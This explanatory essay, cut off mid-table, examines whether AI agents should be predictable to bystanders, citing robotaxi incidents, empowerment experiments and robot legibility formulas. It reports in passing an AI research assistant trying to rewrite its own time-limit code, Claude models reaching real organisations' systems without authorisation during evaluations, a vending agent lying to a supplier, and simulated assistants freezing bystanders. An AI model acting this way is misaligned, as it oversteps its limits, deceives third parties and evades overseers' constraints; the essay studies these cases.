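# Predictability to bystanders as an aim for AI agents, distinct from serving the user

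## What does it mean for an agent to be predictable to people it does not serve?

An AI agent is a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, with some independence, to reach a goal. Most agents work for somebody, such as a passenger, a shopper or a company. They also work among people who gave them no instructions but who form beliefs about what they will do next. An agent is predictable to these people to the extent that its behaviour matches their beliefs. This differs from serving the user well, and the two can conflict.

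Suppose a driverless taxi is carrying a passenger who is late for a train. At a junction, it has to turn left across the path of an oncoming car. It calculates that the gap is just long enough, and going now would save the passenger about ten seconds. The oncoming driver doesn't slow down because she expects the taxi to wait, as cars turning there nearly always do.

The passenger here is the *user*, the person or organisation whose goals the agent serves. The oncoming driver is a *bystander*, anyone the agent's actions affect but whom it does not serve. Bystanders also include the owner of a website that a shopping agent visits and the other party to a trade. The driver's *expectation* is her belief that the robotaxi will wait. *Reliance* is acting on an expectation in a way that leaves one worse off if the expectation is false. The driver relies on hers by not slowing down, since she will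 have to brake hard if the robotaxi turns. *Conformity* means choosing an action because bystanders expect it. A robotaxi that waits because the gap is too short is being careful but not conforming, although its behaviour looks the same to the other driver.

Some cars already have software that can drive with this kind of haste. Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a system that a human driver must supervise, has a "Mad Max" profile, which Tesla advertises as offering "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than its Hurry profile. According to Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*, the US road safety regulator has asked Tesla for information about the profile and holds the human driver fully responsible. A robotaxi has no human driver, so its designers have to decide in advance how much weight to give the passenger's ten seconds against what the other driver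 expects.

### Three aims that come apart

Doing what the user wants, not harming others, and behaving as others expect are separate aims. A single action usually achieves all three, which is probably why people rarely distinguish them.

An agent can be harmful but predictable. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager. After a few weeks, the manager's colleagues could forecast its bookings quite well, but they would still have nowhere to meet.

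An agent can also be harmless but surprising. Suppose a robotaxi pulls over on an empty street, sits for twenty seconds and drives off. A man watching from his window is baffled, but nobody's plans have changed.

One incident comes close to a real case of an agent that is loyal to its user but surprising to bystanders. On 6 November 2026, the California Highway Patrol was holding back traffic on the I-280 freeway while it cleared debris. A driverless Waymo robotaxi came up to the stopped line, edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated. Officers closed the gap and the car settled back into the lane, as Potter recounts in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*. Trying the gap would have been a kind of loyalty to a rider in a hurry. But the people waiting in line had good reason to expect the car to wait with them, and a video one of them shot drew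 more than 3.3 million views.

An agent may need to consider what bystanders expect even if its only aim is to avoid harming them. Someone might object that behaving as others expect is a redundant aim, because surprise is bad only when it hurts somebody. The objection has some merit, but the robotaxi at the junction cannot work out whether turning is harmless without some view of what the oncoming driver expects, because the outcome depends on what she does when the turn surprises her. She might brake smoothly, or she might swerve into the cycle lane. Software that projects her path from her current speed and ignores her beliefs will do worst when those beliefs are wrong.

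### What people will do and what they ought to do

The word "expect" is ambiguous. You can sincerely tell the same friend "I expect you'll be late" and "I expect you to be on time." The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri calls the first kind an *empirical expectation*, which *The Rules We Live By* (2006) defines as a belief that people will follow a rule in a certain kind of situation. It usually comes from watching them follow it for a long time. She calls the second kind a *normative expectation*, and formally defines it as a belief that enough other people think you have a duty to follow the rule. Work on driving tends to use a simpler version, a belief about what others ought to do. This fits the junction better, because what matters there is whether the oncoming driver thinks the robotaxi ought to wait.

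Bicchieri does not count merely prudential "oughts" as normative. Where the rule is to drive on the right, people ought to do so in the sense that they may kill someone or die if they don't. By contrast, people think they owe it to each other to follow a rule of cutting a cake into equal shares.

On her account, a social norm exists when enough people know of a rule and prefer to follow it provided they expect that others follow it and that others think they should. She contrasts social norms with conventions, such as traffic rules, which it is in everyone's own interest to follow once others do. Following a social norm often goes against narrow self-interest. Giving way to a stranger looks more like a norm than a convention, at least when the gap is long enough to take, because the passenger loses ten seconds and gets nothing back. An agent that served only its user would have good reason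 to follow conventions but much less reason to follow norms.

The two kinds of expectation conflict over speeding, since drivers expect others to speed but think people important to them would disapprove of it. *2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index* (Zhang and Steinbach, 2026) reports a survey of about 2,700 licensed US drivers. About 66% said that other drivers in their neighbourhood always or almost always drive too fast on freeways, or 91% including those who answered "sometimes". "Too fast" already contains a judgement, so this question is a slightly imperfect measure of what drivers expect, but the overall pattern is clear. 83% believed that people important to them would disapprove of driving 15 miles per hour over a freeway limit, yet 48% had done so themselves in the previous 30 days.

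Drivers do not quite expect each other to keep to the posted speed limit, though. *Attitudes Toward Speeding* (Steinbach, McDonough and colleagues, 2026) combined focus groups with a survey of more than 16,000 US drivers. Many focus-group participants treated about 10 miles per hour over the limit as acceptable, and they often saw driving slower than the surrounding traffic as a problem. In the survey, 49% agreed that going with the flow of traffic is safer for them than obeying the limit. Three in ten agreed that "No one actually drives the speed limit", according to a news release on the study from AAA (2026), the motoring association. Drivers also disagree with each other. The researchers sorted 21% into a group that sees compliance as part of being a good person, and 16% into one that thinks the driver should decide how fast to go. A driverless car that keeps exactly to the limit obeys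 the law, but it will therefore surprise many of the drivers behind it, and some of them will think it is in the wrong.

In *Being good (at driving)*, Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues (2025) apply Bicchieri's distinction to both human and automated drivers. Four of the seven are from Waymo, so they have a stake in which standard is adopted. They too use speeding as an example, and add drunk driving, which people expect of some drivers but think none should do. Their evidence is mostly crash statistics, which measure what drivers do and only indirectly what anyone expects, so the surveys are better support. Still, nobody wants a car to imitate drunk drivers just because they are common. "Do what others expect" is therefore not a usable instruction until somebody specifies which kind of expectation it means. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues base their own standard, Drivership, on the normative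 kind.

### Why predictability is worth something

Other people plan around what they can predict. A driver who can count on a turning car to wait can watch a cyclist instead. If she relies on the car to wait and it doesn't, she suffers the consequences.

When an agent behaves unpredictably, bystanders sometimes lose only time. Motor1's *The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won't Move* describes a woman who stopped behind two Waymos at a traffic light. When the light turned green, the cars didn't move. She was there for 50 minutes and eventually called the police. She had relied on the ordinary expectation that cars go when the light is green. If the road behind the two cars had been empty, they would have broken the same expectation without delaying anyone outside them. So the value of meeting an expectation depends heavily on how many people have acted on it and how much they have risked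 by doing so.

Philosophers disagree about whether defeating someone's expectations wrongs them only if they suffer a loss. They have debated this mostly over promises, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the positions. For T. M. Scanlon, breaking a promise can wrong someone who reasonably believed it, even if she lost nothing beyond being mistaken about the future. Judith Jarvis Thomson treats a promise as an invitation to rely on it, which means planning around the promised act and not merely believing that it will happen. On views like hers, a broken promise wrongs nobody unless somebody suffered a loss.

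A robotaxi has made no promise to the oncoming driver, so neither view carries over directly. Scanlon's principle covers cases where one person deliberately sets out to assure another, who wants the assurance, and both know this. A car that stops and flashes its lights to wave someone through comes fairly close, but a driver's general assumption that cars wait at this junction does not. Critics of expectation theories, including Joseph Raz, raise the related worry that such theories struggle to explain why the expectations created by promises should bind anyone when so many other expectations do not. If that is right, the man at the window has no complaint against the robotaxi that puzzled him, even on the less demanding theory.

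There may be a better argument for predictability where nobody has relied on it yet. An older view of promises holds that breaking one damages the whole practice of promising, and with it everyone who depends on the practice. Something similar could be true of a fleet whose cars all run the same software. One odd turn on an empty road costs nothing, but thousands of odd turns, seen by enough people, would teach drivers to stop counting on turning cars to wait. (Arguably this is just reliance again, on the part of people who haven't reached the junction yet.)

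### Why the question arises for AI agents

The idea of predictability comes from robot motion planning and traffic research. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026) recounts how Dragan and colleagues formally separated predictable motion, which matches what an observer expects, from legible motion, which makes the robot's goal easy to infer early. In traffic research, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues review definitions of good driving. One lists "predictable" next to "safe", and under another, good drivers fit into the flow of traffic without disrupting anyone.

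Unlike traffic researchers, who have always had to account for strangers, researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, have mostly ignored them. According to Yang and colleagues, the field has largely studied a single agent that serves a single user in isolation. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2025) opens with two quotations that show the gap. The first, from a standard AI textbook, describes a rational agent as one that picks whatever action it expects to maximise its performance measure, and mentions no one else. The second, from the Restatement of Agency, a summary of US law on people who act for others, includes the agent, the principal (roughly, the user) and the third parties with whom the agent deals. A companion paper, *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025), concludes that computer science has "under-theorized"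 both loyalty and those third parties.

Some models do include people other than the user. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) describes one by Gabriel and Keeling with four parties: the AI system, the user, the developer and society. In *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (2025), Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues likewise want agents to respect societal norms as well as the intentions of users and developers. This improves on a model with only one user. Still, "society" only roughly represents the driver of the oncoming car, who has a particular belief about a particular turn, which a social norm may or may not support.

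AI agents now operate among people they do not serve. By August 2026, Waymo was putting driverless cars into 15 US cities, and the number was growing, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). OpenAI's first agent, Operator, released in January 2025, ordered groceries and booked flights by clicking and typing in a web browser. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) considers a user who tells such an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction does not mention the people the agent buys from, sells to or outbids, all of whom are bystanders.

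A user who dislikes what an agent did can change the instruction, while a bystander usually cannot. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found clear effects on third parties in 30 of the artifacts in its corpus on agentic AI, but rarely found any notice to those people or any way for them to challenge what the agent had done.

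## Why can an agent that serves its user well still surprise or obstruct others?

Suppose a hospital robot fetches supplies for a nurse. Its software always picks the action that will get the nurse what she asks for soonest. Between errands the robot waits in the storeroom doorway, because it can set off fastest from there. A patient with a walking frame wants to get through the door and can't. The software doesn't factor in her delay, so the robot stays in the doorway, which saves the nurse three seconds.

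An objective that mentions only the user gives no weight to anyone else's plans. A nurse's robot may still track a patient closely to predict when the corridor will be free, much as it would track a swinging door. But it would occupy the corridor for the same three seconds whether she lost a moment or missed an operation. This can happen without anyone making a mistake, and the nurse may be delighted with the robot. Designers can easily miss the problem in testing, because helping one person rarely hinders another when there is plenty of room. The conflict appears when two people need the same scarce thing, such as a doorway or a gap in traffic.

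The worry that task rewards may ignore consequences people care about is older than today's agents. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), which models firms that use AI agents, traces it to papers by Amodei and colleagues in 2016 and by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in 2020. According to Yang and colleagues, most technical work on such side effects has dealt with passive things, such as objects that an agent breaks or puts out of reach. Unlike an object, the patient has plans, and she can lose the power to carry them out even when everything around her stays intact.

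### Measuring a bystander's loss of control

An assistant usually doesn't know what bystanders want, so Yang and colleagues use a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's goals. This measure, *effective empowerment*, is how much a person's actions affect what happens next. It is calculated as the mutual information between the actions a person takes over the next few steps and the state of the world afterwards. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

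A woman stands in a corridor with a door at each end. She is equally likely to go left to the garden or right to the kitchen, so before she moves there is 1 bit of uncertainty about where she will end up. Knowing which way she went removes that uncertainty, so her actions carry 1 bit of information about where she ends up. If an assistant locks both doors, she stays in the corridor whichever way she walks, so her choice makes no difference and her empowerment is 0 bits.

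Some earlier measures of side effects are based on which states remain reachable, and they can miss this kind of loss. If the assistant carried the woman to the garden on some days and the kitchen on others, she would still get to both places, but she would no longer decide where to go.

Whether an assistant has *disempowered* a bystander depends on what it is compared with. Yang and colleagues compare the trained assistant with a *reference policy*, meaning some other way for the assistant to behave in the same world with the same people. For each, they add up the bystander's empowerment over a whole episode, counting later moments slightly less. Bystander disempowerment is the reference policy's total minus the trained assistant's total, so a positive value means the bystander has less control than it would have had under the reference policy. The bystander's total plays no part in the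 assistant's training, which involves only the user.

They also prove a theorem about when disempowerment must occur. They call an action a *local tradeoff* if, compared with the reference policy, it raises the user's present and future empowerment and lowers the bystander's. Suppose that, over an episode, the trained assistant makes five more local tradeoffs than the reference policy would, and each lowers the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.2 bits. Together, they lower it by at least 1 bit. If the assistant's other changes in behavior raise it by at most 0.6 bits, the bystander must end up with less empowerment overall.

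Stated this way, the theorem is almost trivial, because it follows directly from assuming that the gains are limited and the losses are larger. But it still helps locate the cause of disempowerment. A building may have many doorways where a robot could help a nurse by blocking a patient, but these opportunities alone don't disempower the patient. Disempowerment depends on how often the robot takes them, and so on what its designers trained it to do.

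### What the assistants did in a simulated world

To test this, Yang and colleagues built a set of small simulated worlds, each a five-by-five grid in which a user, a bystander and an assistant move around. The user and the bystander each take the shortest path to a goal square and earn a point for reaching it, then a new goal appears elsewhere. Boxes and walls get in their way. Each layout starts with boxes around the user, so the assistant has something useful to do.

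The researchers generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four levels of assistant capability. The weakest assistant could only push boxes next to it, and the second could also pull them. The third had no body and could move any box at any time. The fourth could do the same and could also freeze the bystander for three steps at any time.

In each layout, they trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment, which requires no knowledge of what the user wants, and others to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. The table gives the percentage of layouts in which the bystander had less control than with an assistant that acted at random, with standard errors.

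| What the assistant can do | Objective: maximise the user's empowerment | Objective: infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% ± 5.0 | 49% ± 5.0 |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% ± 5.0 | 61% ± 4.9 |
| Move any box (no body) | 31% ± 4.6 | 58% ± 4.9 |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% ± 4.4 | 96% ± 2.0 |

The definition counts any drop in control, however small, so the rates measure how often bystanders lost some control, not how much they lost. An assistant that was equally likely to raise or lower the bystander's control would score about 50%, and five of the eight figures lie between 43% and 61%. Those five are decent evidence that helping a user can easily reduce someone else's control, but weak evidence that it usually does. The 96% figure is much harder to explain by an even split between raising and lowering control.

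That figure comes from an assistant that was trying to work out what its user wanted. Yang and colleagues suggest that this assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal, and froze the bystander to remove it. Under the other objective, the assistant estimated the user's future control by assuming that the bystander would move at random. It had therefore already allowed for the bystander's movements and may have gained little by stopping them. Both explanations are hypotheses, but changing the objective clearly moved the rate from 27% to 96% with the same layouts and the same powers.

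Few real assistants can freeze a person, but many software agents could do something similar, such as locking a shared file or cancelling a colleague's booking. An agent with a precise model of its user's needs can also identify who is in the way of meeting them.

More capable assistants did not always do more damage. Among assistants that maximised the user's empowerment, the rate fell from 56% to 31% when they lost their bodies and gained the power to move any box. Yang and colleagues think this is because such an assistant has more ways to help the user, so it is less likely to end up with one that hurts the bystander. An assistant with a body also takes up space. Among assistants that inferred the user's goal, the rate barely changed (61% to 58%, within the noise). The choice of objective made no statistically significant difference for the two kinds of assistant with bodies. It mattered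 only once the assistant was powerful enough to pursue either objective effectively.

The researchers then looked at the layouts where bystanders had lost the most. In one, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them moved some towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal square for the rest of the episode. In another, the assistant arranged boxes into a narrow passage and stood inside it. In a third, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start. The assistant could have moved the box at any time, but it had no reason to because the user's goal never appeared in that corner. In the last, the assistant froze the bystander whenever the bystander tried to move near the user.

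The trapped bystander complicates any simple rule against interference, because the assistant did nothing to the bystander. The bystander counts as disempowered only when the assistant is compared with one acting at random, which would sometimes have moved the box by accident. Compared with an assistant that stood still, the bystander lost nothing.

### Putting the bystander into the objective

An obvious remedy is to train the assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on a set of 110 layouts in which a figure had to pick up a key before its goal counted. The bystander fared much worse in these layouts than in the main set. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them.

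In those 106 layouts, the joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of cases and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also collected more reward, but the user collected significantly less, so the joint objective shifted some of the benefit from the user to the bystander. In the one layout the researchers show in detail, both people still did better than they would have with a random assistant, which suggests that the user may lose only part of the benefit of having an assistant.

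The sum gave both people equal weight, and Yang and colleagues say there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise. To protect a bystander's empowerment, the assistant also has to know what actions that person could take, which is easy on a grid with one bystander but may be unrealistic in a station concourse.

### Control is not the same as predictability

The experiment measures lost control, which can happen without surprise. The colleagues could predict the scheduling assistant's bookings but still had nowhere to meet. In the corridor example, locking the doors even makes the future easier to predict, because the woman knows exactly where she will be in a minute.

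Predictability does help people in one respect, since they can plan around an obstacle they expect. The simulated bystanders could not, because they followed a fixed method of finding a path and never learned from being blocked. Real people might adapt by booking meeting rooms earlier or complaining to the manager, and either could reduce the loss. They might also give up on meetings altogether, and the damage would then be larger than a measurement over a few steps could detect. Yang and colleagues call adaptive bystanders an important extension and acknowledge that their grids may not reflect real settings, where people see only part of what is going on and deal with each other over long periods.

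The experiment supports the fairly narrow claim that an assistant can reduce a bystander's control without being instructed to, and that how often it does so depends heavily on its objective. The experiment does not show how common this is in offices or on roads, and it does not explain why an assistant might surprise bystanders.

### Plans that no person would have chosen

People predict each other's behaviour by thinking of what a person would do. When someone wants to lower a restaurant bill or win a boat race, only a few plans come to mind, and the person acting and those watching mostly think of the same ones. A capable agent searches a wider range of plans and picks whichever scores best. If that plan is unfamiliar, it can surprise people even when they know exactly what the agent is trying to achieve.

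*We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* describes two agents that surprised the developers who had set their goals. One learned to play a boat-racing game and found that it could score more by repeatedly crashing into objects that awarded points than by finishing the race. The other, an AI research assistant with a strict time limit, tried to rewrite the code that imposed the limit. Bystanders usually know less than developers about what an agent is for.

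Human assistants are predictable largely because they rule out many actions without saying so. Kolt asks whether an agent told to make $1 million may use any platform that turns a profit, or whether there are implicit limits. A human employee would assume many limits, and so would the people trading with that employee. An agent that treats the instruction as complete will sometimes break assumptions nobody thought to write down.

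Some of those assumptions are about how much effort a person will make. Suppose someone asks an agent to make sure of a good dinner on Saturday, and it reserves tables at twelve restaurants, then cancels eleven an hour beforehand. The plan works very well for the user and costs them nothing, but it leaves eleven restaurants with empty tables. A person might hold two tables, but few would spend an afternoon on the phone to hold twelve. Restaurants that allow free cancellation rely on this, perhaps without realising it.

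*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a similar problem at a larger scale. A badly configured price-monitoring agent sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service and slows it down for everyone else. The company can see the traffic but can't tell whose account is behind it. The agent isn't following an ingenious plan, but it breaks the same assumption, that checking a price takes somebody a moment of attention.

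More capable agents can break more serious assumptions. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how Claude models working on test tasks reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems.

### Evidence from language-model agents

Most current software agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which are designed around a single user. In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out that standard chat formats put all human input into one "user" role, and that training generally rewards the response to that user. They reviewed 58 studies in which an assistant designed for one person came to involve others, and found 118 distinct risks. Some closely resemble the meeting-room problem. Scheduling agents committed to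 plans before establishing whether everyone affected was free, and agents that gathered information for one person could burden that person's colleagues with requests.

The people affected were mostly other users of the assistant or people who dealt with the user through it. Only 23 of the 123 roles that the review recorded belonged to people with no direct involvement, such as those whose conversation a microphone picked up. Researchers had tested a response to just 32 of the 118 risks. One such response helps a negotiating agent stay loyal to its own side when the other party pressures it, which benefits only the user. Since the review included only studies that identified a risk, its counts reflect where researchers have looked and are weak evidence of how often agents cause trouble.

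Tests of agents can also overlook effects on people other than the user. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, tested 16 models on everyday tasks such as changing a password, and added complications such as an email from a friend asking for a different password. With all four complications present, the average success rate fell from 69.5% to 31.3%. Their grading penalises an agent for changing things outside its task, but the user's request determines what counts as outside, and the harms they describe are to the user. An assistant that reserved every scarce meeting room could pass without penalty if the user had asked for the rooms.

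Simulated businesses come closer to showing what a user-only objective does to other people. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports on models that each had $500, a vending machine and a simulated year to make as much money as they could. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 for a soda but told a second supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had requested from the first and not received. The second supplier relied on the false figure and matched it. To avoid counting honest mistakes, Andon Labs calls a false statement a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it invented the number.

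Customers also fared badly. The earlier Claude Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds across six simulated games, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. If an agent's objective counts only the owner's money, a refund is a pure loss unless the customer might come back.

An agent can do well for its owner without mistreating people. The highest earner that Andon Labs has tested, GPT-6 Astra, averaged $15,515 and never lied, while Opus 5.5 lied and averaged $9,235. This doesn't show that lying was unprofitable for Opus, since the soda trick plainly worked. But the two models treated suppliers quite differently under the same instruction, so something besides the stated objective influenced their behavior, presumably their training.

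The objective an agent is given also affects how it treats others, even when the model has a clean record. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents run six firms in a simulated coffee trade. When two rival roasters were given a revenue target, GPT-6 Astra proposed that the two sell goods back and forth at inflated prices so that both could book the revenue. Such trades deceive anyone who relies on the accounts, such as a lender. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every such proposal, but other models often accepted.

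## How can predictability to an observer be defined, measured and planned?

The natural starting point for measuring an agent's predictability is the probability that an observer gave, beforehand, to what the agent then did. *Surprise* is the negative logarithm of that probability. If a pedestrian gave a delivery robot one chance in two of turning left and it turns left, her surprise is 1 bit. If she gave it one chance in eight, her surprise is 3 bits, and if she was certain it would turn left, her surprise is zero. The logarithm is convenient because it makes the surprise of a whole journey the sum of the surprises at each step.

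Finding the probabilities is the hard part, because people don't have a list of every path a robot might take with a probability for each. Roboticists have mostly avoided this problem by assuming that people expect robots to be efficient.

### Expecting efficiency

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) drew the distinction between predictable and legible motion that much later work uses. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) developed it into a planning method. The setting is a robot arm reaching for one of several objects on a table while a person watches. The arm's motion is predictable if it matches what the person would expect knowing the goal, and legible if the person can infer the goal from it.

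To predict a robot's motion from its goal, the observer needs some idea of how robots move. Psychologists have found that people, even infants, expect an agent to take an efficient route to its goal. Dragan and Srinivasa represent this expectation with a cost function, C, which assigns a number to every path. The more efficient the observer thinks a path is, the lower its cost. If she expects the robot to take the shortest route, C is the length of the path. C describes the observer's expectations, which may have little to do with how much energy the robot's motors use.

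The predictability of a path ξ (the Greek letter xi) is then

predictability(ξ) = exp(−C[ξ])

A path with no cost scores 1, and each extra unit of cost divides the score by about 2.7. The score is exponential so that an observer who expects the shortest path isn't greatly surprised by one that is a centimetre longer. If the probability she gives each path is proportional to this score, her surprise equals the path's cost plus a constant. Planning the most predictable motion therefore means finding the path with the lowest cost by the observer's standards, which is the kind of problem that motion planners already solve.

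### Guessing the goal from the motion

Now suppose the observer doesn't know which object the robot wants. She watches it move from its start S to some point Q and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. Dragan and Srinivasa approximate the result as

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C[path so far] − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

Here P(G) is how likely she thought goal G was before the robot moved, and V_G(Q) is the least effort needed to get from Q to G. The symbol ∝ means the results must still be scaled to add up to 1 across all the goals. The fraction compares a route to G that includes the robot's motion so far with going there directly. If the robot has wasted little effort on its way to G, G is still a good explanation of its motion.

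The legibility score averages the probability of the robot's actual goal, G*, over the whole motion:

legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | path up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) makes early moments count for more. A common choice is f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the motion, so the weight falls steadily to zero.

A small example shows how the two scores can conflict. A robot starts at (0,0) and intends to go to a right goal at (1,5), but it could also go to a left goal at (−1,5). The observer initially thinks the goals are equally likely, and the quantity to minimize is path length. Both goals are 5.10 from the start, so only the remaining distances affect the observer's estimate. On the straight path, the robot reaches height 1 at (0.2,1), where the right goal is 4.08 away and the left goal 4.18. This raises the probability of the right goal only from 0.50 to 0.52.

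Suppose the robot goes to (1,1) first and then straight up. At (1,1) the right goal is 4.00 away and the left goal is 4.47 away, so the right goal's probability is 0.62. This path is 6% longer than the direct one (5.41 against 5.10). Over the whole trip, at a steady speed, the detour raises the legibility score from 0.57 to 0.62 and cuts the predictability score by 27%.

These numbers depend on the scale of the cost function, which represents how strongly the observer expects efficiency. If every cost were ten times larger, the probabilities at height 1 would be 0.72 and 0.99 instead of 0.52 and 0.62, but the direction of the effect would be the same.

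The conflict arises because the start of a direct path to the goal on the right is also a nearly perfect start towards the goal on the left. To show that it is going right, the robot has to move in a way that would be odd if it were going left, and in this layout that movement is slightly odd even if it is going right. The exaggeration came from maximising the legibility score; Dragan and Srinivasa didn't program it in. Animators have long used the same technique.

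Predictability and legibility do not conflict when the possible goals lie in opposite directions. More generally, *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) states that the most predictable path is also the most legible if an efficient path to the actual goal would be very unlikely under every other goal.

### Testing the scores on people

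Dragan and Srinivasa tested whether their scores matched the judgements of 432 people recruited online. Each person watched videos of a character reaching for one of two objects that stood close together. The character was a dot on a screen (a "point robot"), a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human whose head the researchers had cropped out so that viewers couldn't use the person's gaze to identify the target. Each character had a direct path, which scored higher on predictability, and an exaggerated one, which scored higher on legibility.

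To measure predictability, the researchers told people the goal and asked them to draw the path they expected. The participants then watched a video and rated from 1 to 7 how well it matched. Direct paths scored 0.8 points higher on average than exaggerated ones, but the choice of path explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings. To measure legibility, the researchers asked other people to stop the video as soon as they knew the goal. On a score that rewarded fast, correct answers, exaggerated paths averaged 6.75 and direct ones 5.73, while random guessing would have scored about 2.5. The choice of path again explained only about 2% of the variation.

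The predictability result held for the dot and the human but not for HERB. People thought HERB's exaggerated reach matched their expectations at least as well as its direct one. To find out why, the researchers asked five new people how they expected HERB to move and got five different answers. One thought its hand was so big that it would have to come in from the right to avoid knocking over the other object. Another expected it to come from the right because a robot would be more careful than a person. A third expected it to move one joint at a time, in two straight segments. The fourth expected it to grasp the bottle from above, and the fifth expected it to push against the other object as a prop.

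Five people is a small sample, but the finding raises a difficulty for the whole approach. The formula exp(−C) is only as accurate as C, and each observer here seemed to have a different C. A designer could perhaps learn a user's expectations over time, or let the user get used to the robot, but a robot in a station concourse meets thousands of people for a few seconds each and has to use one path for all of them.

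Some evidence suggests that these properties matter when people and robots share a task. Dragan's doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, summarises a study in which people worked beside a robot. Legible motion led to more fluent collaboration than predictable motion, which in turn did better than motion planned only to reach the goal without collisions. The first difference was smaller than the second. But these people were closer to users than to bystanders, because they were the robot's partners and knew roughly what it was there to do.

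### How much exaggeration is too much?

A little exaggeration can make a robot's goal clearer, but with two possible goals, the legibility score keeps rising however far out the robot swings. A robot that only maximized this score would go far out of its way before coming back for the bottle.

Real observers would presumably stop asking which bottle it wanted and start wondering whether it was broken. The formula can't represent this, because it divides all the probability among the goals on the table. As a remedy, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, added a constraint that they call a *trust region*. The planner looks for the most legible path whose cost is no more than a limit β:

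maximise legibility(ξ), subject to C[ξ] ≤ β

In the two-goal example, a path-length limit of 5.30 would rule out the detour through (1,1), which has a length of 5.41. The robot could still go through (0.7,1), a path of length 5.23, and the right goal's probability at that point would be 0.58.

To see where the limit should lie, Dragan and Srinivasa made seven videos of the point robot. One showed the direct path, and the other six had limits that doubled each time, from 10 to 320. These limits were based on squared speed, so they aren't comparable with the path lengths above. Each of the 320 people recruited saw one video, and 297 responses were usable. Legibility rose until the limit reached 40 and then levelled off. The choice of path explained about 20% of the variation, much more than in the first experiment.

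The researchers had expected legibility to fall at the highest limits, but it didn't fall significantly. Most people who saw those paths had stopped the video near the start, so the test didn't measure how legible the middle of the motion was. In a follow-up, the researchers showed 90 people the first half of a path and asked them to guess the robot's target. People were more confident and more often right with the limit of 40 than with either the direct path or the limit of 320. Those who saw the path with the limit of 320 were also much more inclined to believe that the robot was going for neither object.

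A bystander who forms that last belief, that the machine is pursuing neither of its obvious goals, has no basis for predicting what it will do next and may well keep away from it or call for help. The limit of 40 depends on the cost function and the layout, so it doesn't carry over to other settings. Dragan and Srinivasa list finding the right limit for a given situation as an open problem.

### An observer who does not know the goal

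Predictability in this sense assumes that the observer knows the goal. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe predictable motion as what people would expect if they already knew where the robot was heading. People who don't know may find it hard to tell as the robot moves. Someone who has just asked a robot for the green bottle knows its goal, but a bystander rarely does. For example, a driver coming towards a robotaxi at a junction doesn't know where its passenger is going.

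Dragan and Srinivasa do not give a formula for what such a driver expects, but one follows from their model by the ordinary rules of probability. For each goal the agent might have, take the probability of what it would do next if that were its goal. Then average these, giving each goal the weight that the bystander gives it:

P(next action | actions so far) = Σ_G P(G | actions so far) × P(next action | G, actions so far)

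Real drivers don't calculate this average, and many probably rely on a rule of thumb such as "cars here mostly go straight on". The average describes what a bystander would expect if her beliefs were consistent.

Suppose the road to the left leads to a station and the road ahead leads to a hospital. Someone who knew that the robotaxi was going to the station would give a left turn a probability of 90%, and someone who knew that it was going to the hospital would give it 10%. The oncoming driver thinks there is a 20% chance that it is going to the station, so her probability of a left turn is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.26. If the robotaxi turns left, her surprise is 1.9 bits, while the passenger, who knows the destination, has a surprise of only 0.15 bits. A developer who tested predictability on passengers would rate this turn as highly predictable.

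The same averaging changes the two-goal example. The table compares three ways for the robot to reach height 1. The last two columns show how probable each opening is, relative to a direct path towards a goal the observer knows.

| Opening move | Probability of the right goal afterwards | Relative probability for someone who knows the goal | Relative probability for a bystander who thinks both goals equally likely |
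|---|---|---|---|
| Up the middle, to (0,1) | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Directly towards the right goal, to (0.2,1) | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Detour, to (1,1) | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

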